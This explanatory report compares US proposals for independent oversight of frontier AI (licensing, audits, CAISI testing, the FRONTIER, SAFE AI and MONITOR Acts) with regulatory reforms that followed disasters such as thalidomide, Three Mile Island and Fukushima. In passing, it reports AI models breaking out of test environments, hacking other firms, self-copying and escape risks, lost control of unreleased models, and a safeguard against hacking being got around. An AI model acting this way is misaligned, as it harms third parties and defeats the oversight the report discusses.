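# Disaster precedents in proposals for independent oversight of frontier AI

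## The proposals and the disasters they cite

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build these models and have mostly decided for themselves how to test them and when to release them. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of the companies have proposed independent oversight, meaning scrutiny by a body that the developer does not control and that has no duty to promote the industry. To explain what such a body would look like, they tend to cite existing regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the aviation authorities. Many of these regulators gained some of their present powers because of an accident or a scandal.

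### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about how to regulate AI: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The transcript appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. Senator Richard Durbin summed up the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again," and said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation before.

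Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can just decide to build a plant because the NRC governs construction and issues the license. Altman agreed that AI tools should also need a license, and that the agency should be able to revoke it. Marcus also wanted an agency, but Montgomery resisted, saying IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. Senator Peter Welch later repeated the nuclear comparison and added that someone independent should test the system. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy." A hostile article from the same day, Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, says he called the NRC itself a great analogy, which goes slightly further than his words did.

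Marcus leaned toward the FDA as a model. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics, Marcus first proposed a safety review before wide deployment, arguing that somebody should look at a product before 100 million people get it. He later added that a developer should have to persuade qualified outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. In his own answer to Kennedy, Altman proposed a licensing agency, a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Congress was still debating much the same measures in December 2026.

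The two senators running the hearing raised some of the sharpest doubts. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," meaning that an industry steers its regulator toward its own interests. He proposed letting injured people sue instead. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies' scientists would still outmatch them if the agencies lacked money and expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success, including at the FDA.

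Senators kept returning to social media as a past failure, though it involved no physical disaster. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham and Christopher Coons all said that Congress had acted too late on it or had wrongly shielded the platforms from lawsuits.

### What the proposals would do

Laws need a more precise definition of the frontier than "most capable," and most American ones use the amount of computation that went into training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws and the main federal draft of June 2026 all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," which under the state laws means companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 for only three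 models, with around fifteen more between 10^25 (the European Union's threshold) and 10^26. The harms the laws address typically involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A "critical safety incident" is a serious event that a law requires the developer to report.

Proposals for oversight fall into four families, and recent bills mix them.

A licensing agency would apply approval regulation, which bars a company from releasing a product until a government body has reviewed the test evidence and agreed to the release. Governments regulate nuclear reactors and drugs this way. Marcus told Durbin in 2023 that licensing AI would probably require a Cabinet-level organization. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on a September 2026 bill that would create one, a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

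Mandatory outside audits rely on third-party evaluation, in which an organization that is neither the developer nor the government tests the model or checks the company's safety practices. Several bills would have the government license these auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Future of Privacy Forum describes the idea as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review. Some advocates do not consider this sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government must also set the standards.

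At a government testing institute, public employees examine AI models. The United States already has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed agreements to let CAISI evaluate models before release.

State transparency laws require less. A developer must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, but it may release the model even if an official objects to the framework.

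The main proposals, in order:

- **September 2023:** Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license advanced models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which included a controversial duty to be able to shut a model down.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter transparency law.
- **September 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory testing through the Department of Energy, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covered.
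- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with audits at its center.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic began promoting its Advanced AI Framework, the basis of a draft bill that reached the press in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).
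- **July 2026:** Illinois enacted SB 315, which adds compulsory outside audits to the transparency model.
- **July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the draft itself, a pace that surprised the author of *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI urged Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation" and called for industry-led standards, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* recounts.
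- **December 2026:** A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license, joined a revised FRONTIER Act.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. The federal record fits this pattern so far, since no bill on the list that proposes oversight like the NRC's or the FDA's has passed. But federal practice may already go further than the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe MONITOR's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

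The bills also differ over preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of that clause. None of the three bills under consideration in December would preempt stronger state laws.

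### The disasters behind the models

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Most of the institutional models in the debate over independent oversight of frontier AI come from eleven such events.

| Disaster | Date | Harm | Reform that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | 1937 | A medicine with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people | 1938 law: makers must give the FDA evidence of safety before sale |
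| Grand Canyon air collision, US | 1956 | Two airliners collided, killing 128 | 1958 law created a single federal aviation agency |
| Thalidomide, mainly Europe | 1957–61 | A sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies | 1962 US law: proof that a drug works, and explicit FDA approval |
| Three Mile Island, US | 1979 | Partial reactor meltdown, no immediate deaths | NRC tightened training and emergency rules; the industry founded its own inspection body |
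| Bhopal, India | 1984 | Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands | 1986 US law on chemical disclosure and emergency planning; new Indian environmental law |
| Piper Alpha, North Sea | 1988 | Oil platform explosions and fire killed 167 | UK moved offshore safety out of its energy department and required a safety case for each installation |
| ValuJet 592, US | 1996 | Airliner crash killed 110 | Congress ended the aviation agency's duty to promote the industry |
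| Enron, US | 2001 | Accounting fraud and bankruptcy cost investors tens of billions of dollars | 2002 law created an overseer for auditors and protected whistleblowers |
| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | 2010 | Blowout killed 11 and spilled millions of barrels of oil | US split its offshore agency, separating safety from leasing and revenue |
| Fukushima, Japan | 2011 | Three reactor meltdowns; more than 150,000 people left their homes | Japan created a nuclear regulator outside its industry ministry |
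| Boeing 737 MAX, Indonesia and Ethiopia | 2018–19 | Two crashes killed 346 | 2020 US law tightened control of certification work done by manufacturers |

Two ideas in the last column recur throughout the AI debate. A dual mandate legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Congress ended such an arrangement after the ValuJet crash. Delegated certification lets a company's own staff, or a private body, make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Boeing employees did much of that work on the 737 MAX.

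It is safer to say that regulation followed a disaster than that the disaster caused it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling when the thalidomide story broke in 1962 and got a version of it passed. But the NRC, the favorite comparison at the 2023 hearing, opened in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island.

### How an argument from precedent works

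Speakers usually name an agency and leave the argument unstated. Welch, who came closer than most to spelling it out, said that Congress set up a commission when railroads were trampling on farmers and another when Wall Street had no rules, and "I think we're at that point now." The full argument has four steps.

1. A past industry suffered a serious failure.
2. The failure had a particular cause, such as a regulator that also promoted the industry.
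3. A new institution removed that cause, and safety improved.
4. Frontier AI shares the cause, so it needs the same institution.

The first step is rarely in dispute. Each of the others can fail.

Investigators traced the ValuJet crash to a fire that began among oxygen generators in the cargo hold. They blamed the contractor that packed the generators badly, the airline that failed to supervise the contractor, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold. Congress responded by removing the promotion of aviation from the agency's mandate. That duty may explain why the agency was lax about cargo holds, but the crash alone does not establish this.

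Oversight may also work less well, or have greater drawbacks, than its supporters admit. Reason's article argued that the NRC has regulated nuclear power "to near death" and that slow drug approval leads to deaths. Its figure of 12 to 15 years for a drug to get from laboratory to patient is a weak measure of the FDA's own delay because it includes the company's research and trials, but any assessment of a regulator should still count the benefits it delayed. Oversight could also lack resources, as Blumenthal worried. In a markup of one proposed scheme, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release gate at CAISI would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. An AI regulator with the FDA's legal power but not its staff would provide little of the FDA's oversight.

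Citing a precedent also involves claiming that AI is like the earlier technology, and Altman showed at the hearing how selectively people can apply that claim. He accepted the comparison with a reactor license, but when Senator Amy Klobuchar raised election misinformation, he warned against the comparison with social media because the technology was different "and so the response that we need is different." The same objection can be made to the FDA model. Most of a drug's danger to the public begins when patients take it, so a check before sale comes early enough. An AI developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months before any customer sees it, and a check at the point of sale would come too late for anything that went wrong in that time. Hashim and colleagues note that models would also be tested before internal use under the SAFE AI Act, which departs from the drug precedent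 for a good reason.

By late 2026 the bills' sponsors could also cite incidents involving AI. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which quoted her saying that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Incidents like these are warning shots, meaning that they reveal a danger without causing a catastrophe. They bear directly on the fourth step because they are evidence about AI itself, but they cannot settle whether a given institution would have prevented them, which is the third step.

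## Separating the regulator from the promoter of the industry

When an agency both promotes and regulates an industry, its safety and development staff work for the same leaders. If a safety engineer wants to hold back a project and a development manager wants to finish it, one of those leaders decides. That leader can point to finished projects at the end of the year but has no good way to count the accidents that were prevented.

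A regulator that depends on the promoter's budget has a similar problem. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed American reactors and licensed them, and its regulatory staff relied for safety research on the division that developed reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran that division around 1970, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it burns. Engineers in the AEC's own laboratories complained that he was underfunding research into the safety of ordinary plants. Career paths can also discourage strict inspection. Japan's industry ministry moved officials between the agency that inspected nuclear plants and the offices that promoted them, so an inspector who raised problems might soon be working for the officials whose plans he had disrupted.

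Legislators can delete the word "promote" from an agency's duties without moving any of its leaders, budget or staff, so judging a reform requires looking at which of those moved.

### What moved in four reforms

The United States separated regulator from promoter most cleanly in nuclear power, and did so before Three Mile Island. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems on commercial reactors. President Nixon also wanted a single agency to speed up energy research, which the 1973 oil embargo made urgent. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, finding that separating licensing from the commission's other work was in the public interest. Weapons, laboratories and reactor development went to a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, while licensing and inspection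 went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so its staff no longer had to depend on the developers for safety studies.

After Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It found in October 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

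Japan separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion only after the Fukushima disaster. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) sat inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2007 reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy office, but wanted the law to make this clearer. In 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to line up people to ask friendly questions at a public forum.

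A commission that Japan's parliament set up after Fukushima called the disaster man-made. It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that NISA had not made the company act. Parliament passed its reform in June 2012, a few weeks before the commission reported. In September a five-member Nuclear Regulation Authority took over, attached to the environment ministry but legally independent of it. Unlike the American reform of 1974, the new law also directly restricted staff careers, barring those who transferred to the authority from returning to offices that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years.

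After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, the US separated offshore safety regulation from leasing but kept both within the Interior Department. The Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its break-up in May 2010. Revenue collection moved to another part of the department that October, and a year later the rest became two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety, which both reported to the same assistant secretary. The national commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, found that the pursuit of revenue had long outweighed safety at the agency. It recommended a safety authority whose head would serve a fixed term, to insulate them from politics, but Congress never created one.

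Congress left the regulation and promotion of aviation with one agency, the FAA. A month after the ValuJet crash of May 1996, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only mission, and in October Congress rewrote the agency's duties. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they were responding to a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions. The law still directs the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

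The 1996 reform is the weakest of the four precedents for AI. Before the crash, the FAA had rejected a recommendation to put smoke detectors in cargo holds like ValuJet's because it judged that the costs exceeded the benefits. An agency with no duty to promote aviation could have made the same decision, since American regulators routinely weigh costs.

### Where the AI proposals put the regulator

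An AI regulator could be independent of the companies, any department that promotes them, and the president. Proposals that give it strong independence from one of these often give it weak independence from another.

| Proposal | Where the regulator sits | That body's other interests | Main power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, kept in the Commerce Department | Promoting American business, including AI exports | Fines and court injunctions |
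| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | New office in Commerce | Same | Emergency suspension by the Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Same | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Same | No release without approval |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Building AI for science with the developers | No deployment without taking part in testing |
| New York's RAISE Act | State financial regulator | Fostering the state's financial industry | Fines |
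| White House plan, 2026 | Private standards body modeled on a financial regulator | Depends on its funding and supervision | Undecided |

Proposals usually place the AI regulator in the U.S. Department of Commerce, as they did before 2026. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office there. The department has a statutory duty to foster and promote American commerce, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to run a program promoting exports of American AI.

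A department with those duties can still act against an AI company, at least when national security officials are alarmed. In June 2026 the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. Bullock attributes the decision on Fable to Commerce. It is harder to say whether such a department would be as tough about a danger that involves no foreign adversary.

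The Great American AI Act draft comes closest to the offshore reform. It would take CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that does not regulate, and give it rulemaking powers. The draft would also have NIST and the Energy Department advocate abroad for American AI standards, so the move would at least separate CAISI from that promotional work. But CAISI and NIST would both still answer to the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint CAISI's director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, on top of $100 million a year in authorized funding. The fees need not compromise its independence, provided the companies cannot withhold them. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the plants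 it regulates.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the successor to that draft, makes the regulator an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in one line of its definitions. An organization that wants a license to audit developers would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and government accountants would report to Congress every year on whether the auditors remain independent. The bill sets no comparable test for the Under Secretary.

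The Commerce Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, would make the biggest decision, which is whether to suspend a model. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend the model. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If the Secretary put the industry's growth first, no other agency could step in because of the catastrophic risk. By contrast, the NRC's commissioners do not need the Energy Secretary's permission to shut down a nuclear reactor.

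The bill also has the auditor judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make similar judgments, but the FDA does not report to a department whose job is to promote medicine sales abroad. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers.

SAFE AI would likewise let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but public employees would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private organizations for testing. SAFE AI is therefore more independent of the companies than the other two proposals, though not of Commerce.

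Hawley and Blumenthal called for an independent body in 2023, but their 2025 bill relies on the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional role. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have 90 days to start a testing program, and no developer could deploy a covered model without complying. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. The department's laboratories have long experience of secret weapons work, which is a good reason to have them test for dangerous abilities, but they are also partners of the industry. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department builds AI systems for science and works with frontier developers.

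According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a bill from Senator Mark Warner would set up a risk board at NIST and require developers to give the National Security Agency their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. The NSA has no duty to help AI companies grow, but its interests could conflict with safety in a different way. It breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that is good at finding security flaws would be useful for that work.

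New York avoided giving oversight to a promoter of AI by choosing its Department of Financial Services. The department has a legal duty to foster growth in finance, but AI developers are outside that industry. The same distance means it has less expertise in AI. For both constitutional and practical reasons, Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Department of Commerce could.

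The White House plan may offer the least independence from the companies. Kahn and Forlini cite a July 2026 Bloomberg report that officials were reviewing a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. If the new body copied FINRA closely, AI companies would fund their own regulator and the SEC would supervise it. The SEC has little experience testing AI models and must consider how its rules affect companies' ability to raise capital.

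### Independence from the president

Until recently, Congress could set up a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, which is not one of the causes in the statute. The Court ruled six to three that he could fire her, and overruled the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for independent commissions.

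The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields such power for him. An AI regulator that issued licenses or suspended models would almost certainly fall under the same rule. The NRC's commissioners have nearly the same statutory protection as Slaughter had, and Trump had already fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. A FINRA for AI might therefore be supervised by an agency exposed to political pressure, as well as being funded by the industry it regulates.

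On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing that institution's distinct history, which no AI regulator could share. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists questions the Court left open, including one about "inferior officers," who work under a superior such as a department head. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of these officers, but the Court had more recently confined that exception to those with limited duties and no policymaking authority. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would write the rules for a whole industry, so that official would probably not qualify.

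The majority also accepted that an agency exercising no executive power might fall outside the rule. A body that only tested models and published the results, without licensing or punishing anyone, would have a better claim to leaders protected from removal. No court has ruled on such a body, and it would have to give up the power to stop a release. Even its staff might not be protected from dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the Inquirer it was notable that the Court mentioned no exception for the civil service rules that shield ordinary federal employees. SAFE AI's evaluators would presumably rely on those rules if their findings displeased the White House.

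The importance of protecting regulators from presidential removal can be overstated. The commissioner of the FDA has never had such protection. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission thought the NRC lacked direction and recommended replacing its five members with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. Carter kept the five members and strengthened the chairman. Presidential control can help a regulator act faster and give voters somebody to blame. But frontier AI involves only a handful of companies, and a president may want to protect a favored one or punish a disfavored one.

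Congress has other ways to limit that control. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation, quorums (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes. Quorums and supermajorities work only for a commission with several members, and at least two of the three main bills of late 2026 give the decisive power to a single Secretary. These rules also have opposite effects depending on what the regulator does. Without a quorum, a licensing agency could not approve new models, while an agency with only emergency powers could not stop them.

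Senate confirmation would suit a single official better, but the July text of FRONTIER doesn't require it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with the Senate's consent. The bill is stronger on procedure. A preliminary emergency order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. Those rules would have given Anthropic a clear way to contest a suspension in June. They protect companies from a hostile president, but they don't protect the public if a president who favors the companies declines to act.

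### The case for using an existing department

Bullock makes a good case for Commerce. He argues that serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years, that nobody can build the expertise for it in days or months, and that Commerce has decades of experience writing complicated rules. He concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety, but he thinks even an ineffective office would leave legal powers in place for officials to use later.

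The four reforms give this argument little support on speed. The NRC opened about three months after President Ford signed the 1974 act, and Japan's authority opened three months after parliament voted. Both started quickly because they took over existing staff. The Interior Department took more than sixteen months to finish dividing an agency that stayed within the department. Congress could likewise move CAISI's testers to a new agency, although CAISI is far smaller than the AEC's regulatory staff was and the new agency would have to hire many more people.

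Putting the regulator in Commerce does not guarantee that it would use those testers either. The July text of FRONTIER does not mention CAISI. According to the critique of the bill's one-line provision for the office, the earlier draft included funding and authority to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the bill had neither and still gave the office 180 days to write its main rules. Most measures in SAFE AI, which also uses Commerce, would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

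A separate AI agency might not need to be very large. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. By comparison, the NRC oversees more than 90 reactors. After Piper Alpha, Britain moved offshore safety from the department that promoted the industry to its existing workplace-safety regulator, but the United States has no obvious equivalent for software.

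Bullock argues that Congress can start with a flawed office and improve it later. Past changes of this kind were slow. The AEC both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power for 20 years, the Minerals Management Service combined its jobs for 28, and the FAA kept its formal duty to promote aviation for 38. In the offshore and aviation cases, it took a disaster to force the change. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly addresses this delay because its program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

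## Government approval before a model is released

Wherever Congress puts an AI regulator, it must also decide whether a developer can release a new model if the regulator does nothing. Approval regulation bars release until the agency agrees, while weaker arrangements let the developer go ahead unless an official steps in. American law has required approval for aircraft designs since the 1920s, but for drugs only since 1962. Several AI proposals look more like the looser rule that Congress set for drugs in 1938.

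### How drug approval works

From 1906 the federal government could inspect medicines and remove bad ones, but only once they were on sale. The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act made manufacturers send the FDA evidence of safety before they started selling. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, or 180 with an extension, the manufacturer could go ahead. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, had to work around this deadline. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time.

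The 1962 amendments ended approval by default. The FDA now has to say yes, and the company has to supply well-controlled studies showing that the drug works for its stated use. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It asks to begin human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to stop them.
3. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers.
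4. Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients, eventually hundreds or thousands of them.
5. The company submits the full record, and the FDA aims to decide in about ten months, or six for a priority drug.
6. If the FDA refuses, the company can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.
7. After approval, the company must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can order more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

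The last step, follow-up studies after approval, is the weakest, because a company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from finishing a trial that might hurt sales. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examines how well this system would suit AI. It cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later they had completed 26.

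Critics argue that people die waiting for drugs to be approved. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though defenders reply that the number was already falling. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European pipeline. He wants drug regulators to move faster, but he also wants a new check that AI models must pass before release.

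Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials, not the agency's decision. Testers can examine an AI model in days or weeks. A month's delay still hurts a company whose rivals release new models every few months, but much less than a seven-year delay would.

### How aircraft approval works

The FAA approves an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, and each finished aircraft.

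The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply to the design, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. A failure that would destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable," which FAA guidance defines as about one per billion flight hours. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build aircraft that match the approved design.

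A manufacturer that alters the design needs approval for the change, and a large enough change requires a new type certificate. Deciding which changes are large enough takes judgment. The FAA, for example, accepted the 737 MAX as a change to a design from the 1960s.

Once aircraft are flying, the FAA can order every owner to inspect or repair a part, or it can ground the whole fleet. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft and refused to let Boeing raise production of the 737 MAX. Neither step required it to revoke the design's certificate. Companies can challenge FAA orders in court, but in an emergency the aircraft stay grounded while the case is heard.

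### The AI versions

Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and picks the FAA as his model. Under his proposal, a qualified outside tester would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then "block or deter" the release, and Amodei also wants bad releases reversed. He sets no deadline and describes no appeal, though he asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

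Amodei's proposal is looser than type certification, under which an aircraft manufacturer cannot deliver a new design until the FAA approves it. An AI developer would have to complete a test, but could then release the model unless the government objected. Amodei adds that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if models come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes.

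Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is looser still. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would not have to defer to it or to the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's preemption language and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

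Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of drug law. A drug company has to show that its product is safe, and it cannot sell the product if the evidence is unclear. Under the draft, unclear evidence would favor release, although the developer would know far more about the model than the government lawyers trying to block it.

Free speech law provides a respectable argument for involving a court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, named free expression as a subject for later study in its review of the draft Great American AI Act. American courts are hostile to rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said the censor must carry the burden of proof and go to court quickly. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code on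 similar grounds, though the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Whether releasing a trained model counts as speech is unsettled. If it does, a licensing law would need short deadlines and prompt access to a judge.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to modern drug approval. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a model would still need the Commerce regulator's approval before release, even after private testing. Under such a rule, a slow regulator holds back a model as much as a strict one. The FDA was slow until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its reviews in return.

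Under the SAFE AI Act, with its government evaluators inside the companies, the steps differ from MONITOR's:

- **Trigger:** The evaluators test a model before the company deploys it, internally or externally.
- **Test:** The model has to meet safety standards that the government sets.
- **Decision:** The Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous.
- **Emergency:** The Secretary can also order a halt, a power that would begin almost immediately, well before most of the act.
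- **Appeal:** The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "due process" and describes the emergency power as limited to serious and immediate danger.

Resident evaluators have support beyond the bill's sponsors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. SAFE AI would also give CAISI powers that neither precedent includes. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve, which the FAA has never done with Boeing's aircraft, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

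The check before internal use also has support outside Congress. In September, ARI and its allies told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for more examination before internal deployment. The FDA's 30-day window to stop human trials, which comes years before any sale, is a rough equivalent in drug law. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should also need approval for a large training run or for operating a big datacenter. They note that an abandoned drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

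| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | If the decision-maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs under the 1938 law | Manufacturer | FDA | Sale after 60 days |
| Drugs since 1962 | Manufacturer | FDA | No sale |
| Aircraft designs | Manufacturer, under FAA oversight | FAA | No certificate |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organization | Commerce regulator | No release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in the company | Commerce Secretary | Release, if the model meets the standards |
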